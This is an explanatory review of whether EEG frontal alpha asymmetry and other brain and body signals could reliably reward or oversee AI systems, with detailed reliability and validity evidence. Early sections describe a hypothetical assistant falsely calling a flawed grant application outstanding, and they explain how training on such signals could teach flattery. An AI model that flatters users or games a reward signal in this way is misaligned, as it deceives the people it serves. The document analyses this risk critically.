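# Can physiological markers of approval be trusted to oversee or reward AI systems?

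## What the markers are and how an AI system would use them

A physiological marker is a measurement of the brain or body that researchers treat as a sign of a mental state. Developers who train AI systems on human judgements usually collect them as ratings, rankings or button presses. Some researchers propose to infer them from measurements of the brain, face or body instead. These measurements could be used to reward an AI system, or to help people supervise one, if they measure approval well enough.

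Suppose a woman wears a headband with electrodes and reads an AI assistant's answers without rating them. The electrodes record her electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp, and software turns each stretch of recording into a number that represents how much she approved of the answer. The company then trains the assistant to produce answers with higher numbers. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) tested a version of this. Its decoder, a program that infers a mental state from a recording, takes two texts and the EEG of people reading them, and marks one text as preferred.

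### What "approval" means

The number on the company's server could reflect several responses. Liking is pleasure in the moment. Wanting is the motivation to get something or continue with it. Considered endorsement is the judgement a person stands by after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over.

These can differ within a single conversation. The woman shows the assistant a grant application and asks whether it is ready to send. The assistant replies that it is outstanding, which is false because the budget breaks the funder's rules. She enjoys the praise. She asks about more sections, and by the fifth round the compliments give her hardly any pleasure, but she keeps asking for them. Three weeks later the funder rejects the application because of the budget, and she wishes the assistant had bluntly told her to fix it.

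A headband could at best have detected the pleasure and the pull. Her endorsement depended on a fact she did not have while she was reading, so no recording from that hour could contain it. A thumbs-up from the same hour would have been just as wrong. But someone giving a deliberate rating can first check the budget or discount the pleasure of praise, whereas a bodily reaction comes before any such correction.

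### Frontal alpha asymmetry

Psychologists have interpreted frontal alpha asymmetry as a sign of emotion for more than four decades. They calculate it from alpha power, which is the strength, at one electrode, of the EEG waves that repeat 8 to 13 times a second (8 to 13 Hz). To measure alpha power, a researcher cuts the recording into overlapping pieces of a second or two, uses a Fourier transform to split each piece into its component frequencies, averages the results and keeps the power in that range.

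Researchers usually interpret more alpha as less brain activity. Alpha is stronger when people's eyes are closed than when they are open, and Metzen, Genç and colleagues (2021), in *Frontal and parietal EEG alpha asymmetry*, give the common explanation that opening the eyes activates the visual system, which weakens the rhythm. Allen, Coan and Nazarian (2004), in *Issues and assumptions on the road from raw signals to metrics*, consider the assumption reasonably well supported across the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They also say it is difficult to test at the front of the head, because no stimulus engages the frontal regions as clearly as a flash of light engages the visual cortex.

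The index compares two electrodes in mirror-image positions, F4 over the right frontal lobe and F3 over the left:

frontal asymmetry = ln(alpha power at F4) − ln(alpha power at F3)

With a power of 5.5 on the right and 5.0 on the left, the score is 1.7047 − 1.6094, or about 0.095. Subtracting logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a ratio, here ln(5.5/5.0) = ln(1.1), so the score stays the same if both powers change by the same proportion. Thick bone weakens the signal at both electrodes, but if it halved both powers, to 2.75 and 2.5, the score would still be about 0.095. Logarithms also reduce the skew in the raw values, which tend to bunch at the low end with a long tail of high ones. Scores mostly fall between −0.5 and +0.5, according to Allen and colleagues; at +0.5, alpha power on the right is about 65 per cent higher than on the left.

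The score is convenient, but it doesn't show which side changed. If both sides start at 5.0 and the right rises to 5.5, the score becomes 0.095. It also becomes 0.095 if both sides start at 5.5 and the left falls to 5.0. On the usual assumption that a higher value means less activity, the right side became less active in the first case, and the left side became more active in the second.

On the traditional reading, a higher score means relatively more activity on the left, which indicates approach or positive feeling. The psychologist Richard Davidson presented an early paper on the idea at a conference in 1978, according to *Frontal EEG alpha asymmetry and emotion* (Allen, Keune and colleagues, 2018). His review *Emotion and Affective Style* (1992) linked the left frontal region with positive emotions that go with approach, and the right with negative emotions that go with withdrawal. This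 view drew on a theory of two brain systems, one that drives a person towards attractive things and produces some kinds of good feeling, and another that drives the person away from unpleasant things and produces some kinds of bad feeling.

Approach emotions can be unpleasant. Anger, for example, often pushes people towards its target, and Reznik and Allen, in *Frontal asymmetry as a mediator and moderator of emotion*, list it with hope and happiness among the approach emotions. Researchers still disagree about whether the index tracks approach or valence (how pleasant a feeling is).

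Some researchers nonetheless infer feelings directly from frontal asymmetry scores. *Evaluating Aesthetic Experience through Personal-Appearance Styles*, an EEG study of how people judge styles of dress and appearance, treats a positive score as a more positive emotional response. A company that used frontal asymmetry to reward its AI assistant would have to make the same inference for every answer. Davidson made a more modest claim in *Anterior electrophysiological asymmetries, emotion, and depression* (1998), where he called individual differences in frontal activation a contributory cause of a person's emotional style, neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

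### Other signals from the brain, face and body

An error-related potential (ErrP) is an EEG response to perceiving an error, whether the person or a machine made it. Someone who watches a robot arm reach for the wrong cup may produce one within a second. The feedback-related negativity (FRN) is a similar brief response to the outcome of a choice, such as a win or loss in a gambling game, and is usually larger when the outcome is bad. Detecting either response requires knowing when the event happened, so that the software can examine the right fraction of a second. That moment is clear when a cursor jumps, but may not be when a paragraph gradually turns out to be misleading.

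Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) sends light through the skull to track blood oxygen in the outer brain. Like EEG, it works with wearable equipment, but blood oxygen responds more slowly than the electrical activity EEG measures. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues propose fNIRS as a source of feedback for training artificial agents in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*.

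Cameras can record facial expressions, and electrodes on the skin can pick up muscle movements too small to see. Researchers have long distinguished between kinds of smile. In a Duchenne smile, the muscle around the eye contracts along with the one that lifts the corners of the mouth (Ekman, Davidson and Friesen, 1990, *The Duchenne smile*). Sweat raises skin conductance, which serves mainly as a sign of arousal, whether pleasant or not. Heart rate changes with emotion, but also with effort, posture and breathing.

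### Rewarding a system and watching over it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training AI models on human judgements. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the picked answer in each pair scores higher than the other. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher.

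The fitting step usually uses a simple penalty, ln(1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* is the score of the picked answer and *b* is the score of the other. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the picked answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Harada and Oseki fit their EEG decoder with the same formula. The only information the formula uses from the person is which answer they picked, so it can't distinguish an answer picked because it was true from one picked because it was pleasant or short.

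A bodily marker could replace the picks or serve directly as the score. Either way, it becomes part of a reward signal, the number that training pushes up. The marker therefore has to rank answers correctly across everything the system might produce, including answers unlike those researchers used to check it. Random noise slows learning, but more data can average much of it out. A consistent error does more harm because training reinforces it. For example, the system learns to give praise if praise raises the score whether or not the work is good.

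An oversight signal helps people notice, stop or review bad behaviour, and it need not be used for training. For example, a robot could halt whenever the person watching it produced an ErrP, then wait for a yes or no. The marker can be coarse, because it does not have to rank acceptable movements. Its usefulness depends on how many bad actions it misses, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it raises alarms in time. A mistake that the watcher doesn't notice produces no ErrP, however serious it is. If developers later train the robot to avoid alarms, the alarm becomes a reward signal and has to meet the stricter demands on reward signals.

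Some uses fall between the two. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts EEG into a probability that a viewer is satisfied with a generated picture. If the probability is below 0.5, another model rewrites the prompt and the image generator tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The loop selects pictures by this score, so if the decoder scored surprise as satisfaction, the loop would tend to stop on surprising pictures. But the error wouldn't enter the generator's weights, the learned numbers that govern its behaviour, because the loop never changes them.

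### Why researchers want such signals

Explicit ratings take effort because someone has to select, train and coordinate the raters and keep them attentive. Implicit feedback, meaning reactions people have without deliberately rating anything, could in principle come from anyone who is reading anyway. It could also help people who cannot easily type or speak, which is the main reason Zhang and colleagues give for their interface.

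In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) object that explicit feedback conveys little information and comes after the fact. A thumbs-down at the end of a long answer does not show which sentence caused it, whereas an EEG amplifier takes hundreds of readings a second.

Another hope is that physiological reactions are hard to fake. Politeness, boredom or eagerness to please the experimenter can distort raters' answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) presents ErrPs as attractive because they arise automatically and involuntarily, without interrupting the task. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain" and argues that automatic brain responses have a degree of objectivity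 that deliberate ratings lack.

The hope is reasonable, but it concerns only one kind of deception. A reaction that the woman cannot fake protects the company if she misreports her feelings, but it doesn't protect her from an assistant that uses flattery to produce a genuine reaction.

Physiological markers also save only some of the effort of collecting ratings. Harada and Oseki need explicit preferences to train their decoder before it can work from readers' physiological responses alone, and Zhang and colleagues need people to mark pictures as satisfying or not. Because a decoder trained this way learns to match the ratings, it can learn the raters' politeness along with their preferences.

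### Reliability, validity, traits and states

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Psychologists check it within one sitting, by comparing different minutes of a recording, and across sittings, by measuring the same people again. Test-retest reliability is high when the people who scored high the first time also score high the second time. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

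Poor reliability limits the correlation that researchers can expect to observe between two measures. According to Allen and colleagues, the largest correlation they can expect is the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities. If a brain index has a reliability of 0.64 and a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.81, that maximum is √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72, even if the underlying qualities are perfectly correlated.

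That rule is about differences between people, but a reward signal depends on differences between one person's reactions to different answers. Suppose everyone's score rose by exactly 0.05 after a good answer and didn't change after a bad one. Because the rises are all equal, they couldn't be used to rank people, and their reliability in the psychologist's sense would be zero, but they would still distinguish every good answer from every bad one.

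A trait is a lasting feature of a person, and a state is a passing condition. Researchers use frontal asymmetry to measure both, typically recording people at rest for a trait and during an emotional task for a state. Allen and colleagues add a layer between them, the occasion, which includes the day's mood, a recent quarrel and the atmosphere of the laboratory. For example, one reader might usually score 0.20. Bad news that morning lowers the score by 0.06, and an answer from the assistant raises it by 0.01, giving 0.15. A second reader usually scores −0.10, has an ordinary morning and reacts to the same answer with a rise of 0.05, giving −0.05. The raw scores make the first reader look far more approving, although the second reacted five times as strongly. Only the change caused by the answer is feedback on it, and software can isolate that change only with a good estimate of each reader's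 baseline that day.

Validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects what people say it measures. A reliable measurement can have no validity at all. For example, if a headband measured only the shape of the wearer's skull, its scores would be consistent from week to week but contain no information about the AI answers the wearer was judging.

Validity is hard to establish from laboratory experiments because an experimenter puts people into a known state and observes how often the marker appears, whereas a reward system must infer the state from the marker. Donoso, an advocate of brain-based training, concedes that this inference is not straightforward. In a hypothetical example, the marker appears in 80 per cent of the moments when a reader approves of an answer, and in 40 per cent of the moments when she is merely curious, amused or annoyed. When the marker appears, it correctly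 indicates approval two times out of three if she approves of half the answers, but only one time in three if she approves of one answer in five.

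## Studies that measure the same people more than once

Reliability is easier to check than validity, because researchers only have to record the same people again and compare the scores. Metzen and colleagues ran what was then the largest such study of alpha asymmetry, with 370 adults aged 20 to 70. Each person came to the laboratory twice, 57 days apart on average. On both days, the researchers recorded them at rest before and after about two hours of mental tasks, each time for about two minutes with their eyes closed and two with their eyes open. This gave eight short recordings per person. The researchers used a 64-electrode system on the first day and a 32-electrode system from another manufacturer on the second.

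Alpha power was very stable. The ICC between the recordings before and after the tasks ranged from 0.87 to 0.94 across eight electrodes. Frontal asymmetry, which the researchers calculated from the same recordings, was much less stable. At F3 and F4, the pair of electrodes that psychologists use most, its ICC was 0.68 with eyes closed and 0.65 with eyes open on the first system, and 0.56 and 0.60 on the second. The other three pairs, one nearer the temples and two towards the back of the head, had higher ICCs, from 0.72 to 0.88.

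All these figures compare recordings made about two hours apart on the same system. They don't show whether someone would get the same score on another manufacturer's equipment two months later, which a company would need to know before letting readers switch headsets.

Metzen and colleagues also expected to find slightly more alpha on the left than on the right at the front of the head, averaged over everyone, because earlier studies had. At F3 and F4, the average was indistinguishable from zero in six of the eight recordings and about 0.02 in the opposite direction to the one expected in the other two. This matters little for a reward signal, which depends on changes in a person's score. The effect of eye activity on the recordings matters more. The researchers had removed the eyes' electrical activity, and when they repeated the analysis without this step, a clear asymmetry appeared at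 the pair near the temples, while the reliability at F3 and F4 fell on one of the two systems. People move their eyes constantly while reading, so a headband that handled eye movements badly could report an asymmetry that came partly from the eyes.

Low reliability may also help explain why studies of frontal asymmetry disagree, as Metzen and colleagues suggest. Ziogas, Ruch and colleagues (2026), in *Test-retest reliability analysis of resting-state EEG measures*, suspect the same cause behind conflicting findings on resting EEG and memory. But low reliability can only be part of the explanation. If the index has a reliability of 0.60 and a questionnaire has 0.81, an underlying correlation of 0.30 should appear as about 0.21, which a small study could easily miss but a large one should find.

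### Weeks and months

Tomarken, Davidson and colleagues (1992), in *Psychometric properties of resting anterior EEG asymmetry*, recorded 85 women twice, three weeks apart, for eight minutes each time. According to Metzen and colleagues, the correlations between the two recordings were 0.53 to 0.66 at the middle of the frontal region. Among the other studies they list, one found a correlation of 0.57 over a month, but with only 10 people. Another found 0.61 over three months in people with depression. A study of 99 people with and without depression found 0.54 to 0.60 across frontal and parietal sites.

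Scores agree about as well after three weeks as after two hours. This is odd, because if frontal asymmetry drifted slowly, the agreement should be clearly better after two hours. The length of the recordings may partly explain this, since Tomarken's were about four times as long as Metzen's and longer recordings average out more noise. Two hours of mental tasks may also have changed people's state about as much as three weeks of ordinary life.

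Hagemann, Naumann and colleagues (2002), in *Does Resting Electroencephalograph Asymmetry Reflect a Trait?*, tried to separate noise from real change. They recorded 59 people on four occasions and analysed the scores with latent state-trait theory, a method that compares several measurements from each occasion. If a person's measurements on Monday agree with one another but differ from those on Friday, noise is unlikely to explain the difference, so the method attributes it to the occasion. For most regions of the scalp, lasting differences between people accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance and the occasion for about 40 per cent, with negligible measurement error.

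On this account, the retest correlation is only about 0.6 mostly because people's brains were actually in a different condition the second time. Hagemann and colleagues suggest averaging over several occasions. Averaging over four reduces the variance due to the occasion from 40 units to 10, while the variance due to the trait stays at 60, so the trait accounts for about 86 per cent of the remaining variance. This helps a psychologist who wants to measure temperament, but not a company that wants feedback on a single answer.

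Measurement error is also negligible only in long recordings. Tomarken and colleagues recommended at least eight minutes. According to *Prefrontal Asymmetry and Parent-Rated Temperament in Infants*, Towers and Allen later reached an internal consistency of about 0.70 with 40 two-second pieces of recording. From that figure, the standard formula for shortening a test predicts a consistency of about 0.23 for five pieces, or roughly ten seconds of recording.

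All these studies recorded people at rest. Koller-Schlaud, Querbach and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Frontal and Parietal Alpha Asymmetry*, came closer to what a reward signal would require, because they measured asymmetry while 23 healthy adults looked at emotional faces. The scores had moderate to high reliability within a session but much lower reliability a week later. Metzen and colleagues give the correlations as 0.30 to 0.45 for a group of sites that includes F3 and F4, and 0.63 to 0.73 for the others. These numbers are rough, because in a sample of 23 an observed correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.73. Reliability rose somewhat when Koller-Schlaud and colleagues left out people whose self-rated mood or empathy with the faces had changed, which fits Hagemann's finding that part of the instability comes from changes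 in the person.

### Why the difference is less reliable than its parts

Frontal asymmetry is the difference between alpha measurements on the left and right. People with strong alpha on the left usually have strong alpha on the right too. Subtraction cancels this shared strength, which accounts for much of the difference between people and therefore much of each measurement's reliability.

Let *r* be the reliability of each side and *c* the correlation between the sides, and give each side a variance of 1. The difference then has a variance of 2(1 − *c*). The errors on the two sides don't cancel if they are independent, so they contribute 2(1 − *r*) to that variance. Subtracting the errors leaves 2(*r* − *c*) of real variance. Reliability is the real share of the total:

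reliability of the difference = (r − c)/(1 − c)

If *r* = 0.92 and *c* = 0.80, the reliability of the difference is 0.12/0.20, or 0.60, so two excellent measurements produce a difference with mediocre reliability. The value of 0.92 is typical of Metzen's figures for alpha power, while 0.80 is just a round number. If *c* were 0.90 instead, the reliability of the difference would fall to 0.20.

The formula holds when both sides are equally reliable, have the same spread and have independent errors. If the two measurements share their errors, subtraction can improve reliability. For example, in one dataset from *Test‐Retest Reliability of Single Spectral Power and Spectral Power Ratios* (2025), many measures of power in a single frequency range had ICCs near or below zero between two sessions, while several ratios of one range to another exceeded 0.75. These ratios compared frequencies rather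 than sides of the head, but the same principle applies because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference. A likely explanation is that the whole signal became stronger or weaker from one session to the next, and taking the ratio removed that change.

A reward signal would need a second subtraction, because software would also have to subtract a baseline recorded just before the reader sees the answer. *Frontal alpha asymmetry and instructed satisfaction-rating changes after price presentation* (2026), a pilot study of how people react to prices, uses such a baseline in each trial. The formula applies again to this subtraction. If the asymmetry score has a reliability of 0.60 and the scores before and during the answer correlate at 0.50, the reliability of the change is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20. For this reason, Lopez, Monachino and colleagues (2023), in *Stability, change, and reliable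 individual differences in electroencephalography measures*, tell researchers who study such differences to test the reliability of the difference itself rather than infer it from the two conditions.

### How large a change has to be

The typical error of a single measurement, in the units of the score, is the standard deviation between people multiplied by √(1 − ICC). Metzen's scores at F3 and F4 had a standard deviation of about 0.09. With an ICC of 0.60, the typical error is 0.09 × √0.40, or 0.057. A change between two recordings contains two such errors, which together have a typical size of 0.057 × √2, or 0.080. Chance alone produces a change larger than 1.96 × 0.080, or about 0.16, only one time in twenty. So one person's score has to change by about 0.16 before an observer can be reasonably confident that the change isn't noise.

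That is a large change, nearly twice the standard deviation between people, and it corresponds to a change of about 17 per cent in the ratio of right to left alpha power. If an answer raised a reader's score by 0.05, researchers could not detect it from a single comparison.

A higher ICC doesn't always mean a smaller error. Mathewson, Hashemi and colleagues (2015), in *Regional electroencephalogram (EEG) alpha power and asymmetry in older adults*, recorded 38 people with an average age of 71 before and after a visual task. On average, they had more alpha on the right than on the left at the front of the head, the reverse of what Metzen and colleagues had expected. Their ICCs for frontal asymmetry were 0.84 with eyes closed and 0.81 with eyes open, well above Metzen's, because scores differed far more from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Each score was less precise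 than Metzen's. The same calculation gives a typical error of 0.14, so a change in one person's score would have to exceed about 0.39 to be distinguishable from error.

The threshold of 0.16 is a rough guide to what would happen with an AI assistant. It counts every change over two hours as error, including real changes in a person's state. Comparing moments a few seconds apart would remove many of these slow changes. But Metzen's recordings lasted minutes and a reaction to a sentence lasts seconds, so each measurement would be much noisier. Averaging reduces the error but requires collecting many reactions.

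### Wearable headsets

These figures come from laboratory equipment that trained staff fitted and checked. Consumer headsets vary more. *Comparison of Medical and Consumer Wireless EEG Systems* (2017) reports repeated recordings with four wireless systems at an electrode on the left of the forehead. With three of them, the power in each frequency range changed by at most 5 per cent between recordings. With the fourth, a consumer headband called Muse, it changed by up to about 22 per cent. The asymmetry score would not be affected if both sides changed by the same percentage. But if only one side rose by 20 per cent, perhaps because an electrode sat slightly differently, the score would shift by ln(1.2), or 0.18, whatever the wearer felt. That shift is larger than the change needed, by Metzen's figures, to distinguish a difference from noise.

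Morrone, Mellor and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility and Test‐Retest Reliability of Wireless Dry‐Electrode EEG*, tested an EEG headset with dry electrodes, which need no conductive gel and take minutes to fit. Ten men who practised combat sports wore it under a virtual-reality headset while they boxed, and repeated the session 24 hours later. The ICCs for EEG power ranged from 0.21 to 0.86 across all measurements, and from 0.39 to 0.64 during the boxing. Boxing is a much harsher test of the equipment than reading, and ten people are too few for precise estimates.

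Morrone and colleagues did not calculate asymmetry, but their results show why it can be unreliable. The least reliable electrode, P3, had an ICC of 0.26, and the most reliable, P4, in the mirror-image position towards the back of the head, had 0.73. When the two sides differ in reliability but have the same spread, *r* in the formula is the average of their reliabilities, here 0.495. Even if the two sides correlated at only 0.30, the difference between them would have a reliability of about 0.28, so one badly fitting electrode can make an asymmetry score unreliable however good the other electrode is.

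A headband's small number of electrodes seems to be less of a problem. In *State sensitivity and five-year longitudinal stability of resting-state EEG biomarker candidates*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) analysed laboratory recordings from 64 electrodes, then repeated the analysis with as few as four. Alpha power at the back of the head responded to opening and closing the eyes almost exactly as strongly as it had with all 64, and its stability over five years remained good. Because the recordings came from a laboratory cap, the results are little evidence of how loose contacts and movement affect the signal, and these are likely to be the main difficulty outside the laboratory.

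### Responses to wins and losses

Some other brain responses seem more repeatable than frontal asymmetry. Many researchers now study the FRN as the reward positivity, the extra positive voltage that follows a win compared with a loss. Amir, Holbrook and colleagues measured it in 279 women and again in 187 women eight weeks later (*The psychometric properties and clinical utility of neural measures of reward processing*, 2023). Internal consistency was excellent both times, and test-retest reliability was good.

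The reward positivity is also a difference between two responses, and it loses reliability in the same way. In *Examining sources of variability in repeated testing of the reward positivity* (2026), people took the same test five times in one session. The response to each kind of outcome had excellent reliability on its own, but the difference between the responses had only moderate reliability. The P300, a response about a third of a second after a rare or important event, had an ICC of 0.91 in the same study. These numbers describe averages over many events, so they don't show that software could recognise a win from a single response.

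Expensive equipment doesn't guarantee better reliability. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanners track blood oxygen throughout the brain, including deep regions that respond to reward and that EEG cannot measure well. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* (2025) reports test-retest reliabilities of 0.07 to 0.15 for one reward task and from near zero to 0.36 for another, though in a small sample. Lopez and colleagues note that debate about the reliability of MRI has led some to describe cognitive neuroscience as "at a crossroads" in studying differences between people.

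### Ranking people and tracking their reactions

A low ICC makes a marker poor for comparing people, but doesn't necessarily rule it out as a reward. In the flanker task, for example, people indicate which way the middle arrow in a row is pointing. Almost everyone is slower when the neighbouring arrows point the other way, so the task demonstrates distraction very well. But because people slow down by similar amounts, it is poor at showing who is more distractible. Hedge and colleagues called this the reliability paradox. An effect is easy to reproduce when people vary little in it, so the most reproducible effects are often bad for ranking individuals.

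How to interpret an ICC also depends on what researchers expect to stay the same. *Can we measure individual differences in cognitive measures reliably via smartphones?*, a flanker study with a design similar to Hedge's, retested people after about a week on the assumption that each person's susceptibility to distraction had not changed. That assumption is reasonable for distraction but less so for a reaction to a face or an answer, because someone can enjoy a compliment one day and find it tiresome a week later. Lopez and colleagues accept low reliability between sessions when a marker is meant to track a temporary state, as long as the marker is consistent within each session.

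Conversely, a marker can rank people consistently but hardly change when their state does. Park and colleagues measured the frequency at which each person's alpha rhythm is strongest. Over five years, it had an ICC of 0.73 in 208 adults, higher than most of the figures for frontal asymmetry over a few weeks. Yet its average fell only from 9.95 Hz to 9.70 Hz when people opened their eyes. Alpha power at the back of the head had a higher ICC, 0.84, but fell from 45 to 19 per cent of total power when the eyes opened. It is therefore much easier to identify someone's state from alpha power than from alpha frequency, though one could hardly tell this from the two ICCs.

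A marker's average level can drift while people stay in nearly the same order. In Mathewson's study, alpha power rose at every site after the visual task. At F3, with eyes closed, the mean logarithm of alpha power rose from 0.93 to 1.15, although the two recordings had a correlation of 0.96. A reward based on alpha power alone would have raised or lowered the score of whatever people saw last, simply because they had been in the laboratory longer. The asymmetry score, the difference between F3 and F4, showed no clear change because alpha power had risen on both sides. Subtracting one side from the other makes the measure less reliable, but here it removed a bias that would have damaged a reward signal more than random noise would.

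Consistency within a session is therefore the most relevant retest result for rewarding an AI system, and Koller-Schlaud and colleagues found it was moderate to high for frontal asymmetry. But their coefficients compare people, showing that viewers who scored high in one part of the session tended to score high in another. That could happen even if every viewer had the same score for a face she liked as for a face she disliked.

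## Experiments that test what frontal asymmetry responds to

Researchers test whether frontal asymmetry changes with people's feelings by provoking different feelings and comparing asymmetry scores between conditions. They have shown people photographs of snakes, insulted them, offered them money and given them diluted vinegar to drink. Most researchers describe a higher score as more left frontal activity.

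### Positive feeling or approach

Researchers first linked the left side of the brain to good feeling by studying people with brain injuries. Sabu, Stuldreher and colleagues (2022), in *A Review on the Role of Affective Stimuli in Event-Related Frontal Alpha*, cite early clinical reports of patients who became fearful and pessimistic after damage to the left hemisphere, and of others who became euphoric after damage to the right. From the late 1970s, psychologists looked for a similar pattern in the alpha waves of healthy people. In a 1992 experiment by Sobotka and colleagues, 15 students responded to arrows by pressing or lifting a finger, with a reward at stake on some trials and a punishment on others. They had more left frontal activity on reward trials and more right frontal activity on punishment trials. In a 2000 study by Kline and colleagues, 58 women had more left frontal activity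 when they smelled vanilla than when they smelled plain water or valerian, which smells unpleasant.

These experiments can't separate valence from approach, because people usually want to approach what they like. *Frontal EEG Asymmetry of Mood*, a short review, notes more generally that the valence and approach theories differ in concept but mostly predict the same results.

Anger is an exception because it is usually unpleasant but often goes with approach. The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones and his colleagues began to study it for this reason in the late 1990s. In *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion*, Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and Summerell (2017) write that anger often arises when something blocks a person's goal. If a vending machine takes someone's money but doesn't release the candy, anger strengthens the urge to get the candy out. Anger should therefore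 shift frontal activity to the right if asymmetry tracks valence, but to the left if it tracks approach.

In an experiment that Harmon-Jones and colleagues published in 2003, described in *Chapter 9* of an online psychology textbook, students heard a radio editorial about a rise in tuition fees. The researchers asked some students to sign a petition against the rise and told the others they could not prevent it. According to *Asymmetric hemisphere activation in tenderness*, an EEG study of emotional films, the students who believed they could do nothing still reported anger, but their left frontal activity did not increase. This is hard to explain by valence, because both groups were angry and differed mainly in whether they could act.

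Posture seems to matter as well. Bownds (2009), in *taking it lying down*, reports an experiment in which Harmon-Jones and Peterson insulted people who were either sitting upright or reclining. The insult raised left frontal activity in the people who sat upright. In those who reclined, activity was about the same as in upright people who had not been insulted.

Other researchers changed brain activity directly. *Stimulating Self-Regulation* describes an experiment in which people wrote an essay on a controversial topic and then received 15 minutes of weak electrical stimulation through electrodes at F3 and F4. Next they read insulting comments on the essay, supposedly from another participant, and played a game in which they could blast that person with unpleasant noise. People whose stimulation favoured the left side behaved more aggressively. This supports a causal link between left frontal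 activity and the urge to attack someone, which is very different from approval.

Critics doubt that anger cleanly separates the two theories. *Issues in localization of brain function* summarises two of their objections, that anger can include an urge to avoid and that some people find it partly pleasant. Harmon-Jones tested the second objection with a questionnaire on attitudes to anger. Some people did judge anger as positive, but this did not explain the link between a tendency to anger and left frontal activity.

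Some results also fit poorly with the approach account. In one study, soccer players imagined that a coach had unfairly kept them out of a match. Some imagined going up to the coach to protest, and others imagined backing out of the locker room and swearing silently. Left frontal activity did not differ between the two groups, although only the first imagined approaching anyone. Group averages also hide large differences between people. *Determination of hemispheric emotional valence in individual subjects* criticizes Harmon-Jones for reporting only group averages for one experiment with 42 women, even though the women seem to have varied considerably.

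The anger experiments are better evidence that frontal asymmetry tracks approach than that it tracks valence, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to measure approval. An AI assistant's user is usually in the same position as the students with the petition, because she can act on her anger by typing a reply. Suppose the assistant gives her the same wrong spreadsheet formula for the third time, and she is furious and starts typing a correction. On the approach account, her left frontal activity should rise, and the company's software would record approval. Another user gets the right formula at once and is pleased, but his score may be lower than hers because he has nothing left to pursue.

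None of these experiments involved anger at a chatbot. Other studies also found more left frontal activity in people who strongly disapproved of something. According to *Frontal asymmetry as a mediator and moderator of emotion*, people who were more opposed to racism had more left frontal activity when they looked at pictures of it.

Low scores are ambiguous too. *Frontal asymmetry and motivational systems* describes recent work that links right frontal activity to motivational control rather than to avoidance. If motivational control includes holding back an impulse, a reader might lower the assistant's reward by stopping herself from trusting a compliment she enjoys.

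### Pictures, films, food and games

Sabu and colleagues collected 61 studies that measured frontal asymmetry during an emotional event rather than at rest. For each study, they recorded whether the event alone changed asymmetry as the approach account predicts, whether there was only a trend, or whether there was no effect. Their ratings add up as follows:

| What people saw or did | Studies | Significant effect | Trend | No effect |
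|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and sounds | 18 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Videos | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Real objects, people and places | 11 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Games | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Other tasks, such as imagining or writing | 12 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 61 | 22 | 4 | 35 |

If the index never responded to anything, about three of the 61 studies would still have significant results by chance, at the usual threshold of one in twenty. Twenty-two had significant results, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But researchers often leave null results unpublished. Sabu and colleagues mention one that appeared only in a footnote of a paper about something else, and they conclude that the effect is not easy to find.

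In one successful experiment, 41 people cooked and tasted two stir-fries, one with chicken and one with mealworms. Asymmetry differed in the expected direction throughout, and the difference was significant while the food was frying. But when 70 people tasted ordinary drinks and diluted vinegar, their asymmetry did not differ detectably between the two. This might be because lifting a cup disturbs the recording, but another team had people drink through tubes and also found no effect.

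Brouwer and colleagues recorded 71 people while they read a novel, which is close to what a user of an AI assistant does. They found higher asymmetry during emotional passages than during unemotional ones, which suggests that text can change frontal asymmetry. The study didn't compare passages people liked with passages they disliked, so it doesn't show that the measure can tell the two apart.

In 20 of the 35 studies with no overall effect, researchers found a significant effect that depended on the person or on some other condition. Pictures of emergencies shifted asymmetry in people with panic disorder but not in healthy people. Pictures of dessert had no effect on average, but women who liked dessert more, or had gone longer without eating, had more left frontal activity when they saw them. Such results make sense if a picture motivates only some people. They are also easier to get by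 chance, because a researcher who compares several groups and conditions has more opportunities to find a difference.

The theory's flexibility adds to this problem. Sabu and colleagues associate anger with the left side in their introduction, but later describe a shift to the right during an anger film as expected. The film study, *Asymmetric hemisphere activation in tenderness*, reports that the shift was non-significant. If researchers can count a shift in either direction as a success, the number of successes is weaker evidence for the theory.

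Uusberg, Uibo and colleagues (2014), in *Approach-avoidance activation without anterior asymmetry*, tested whether the poor result for pictures might be because pictures don't move people much. They showed 70 students five kinds of picture, from very pleasant to unpleasant. The pictures changed what the students said they felt, and also changed the late positive potential, an EEG response to things that matter to the viewer, but did not produce the expected asymmetry, either on average or in individual students.

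*Exploring Brain Dynamics Within the Approach–Avoidance Bias* (2025) reports a similar failure. In response to pleasant and unpleasant pictures, 43 people pulled a joystick towards themselves or pushed it away. They moved about 2.7 per cent faster for the pleasant ones, and another EEG response differed between the two kinds of picture within about a tenth of a second. Frontal asymmetry did not differ, either at F3 and F4 (p = 0.961) or when averaged over groups of neighbouring electrodes (p = 0.604). The analysis covered only about a second after each picture appeared, which is very little for measuring alpha, but a company that wanted to know which sentence of an answer a reader liked would have little more time to measure each one.

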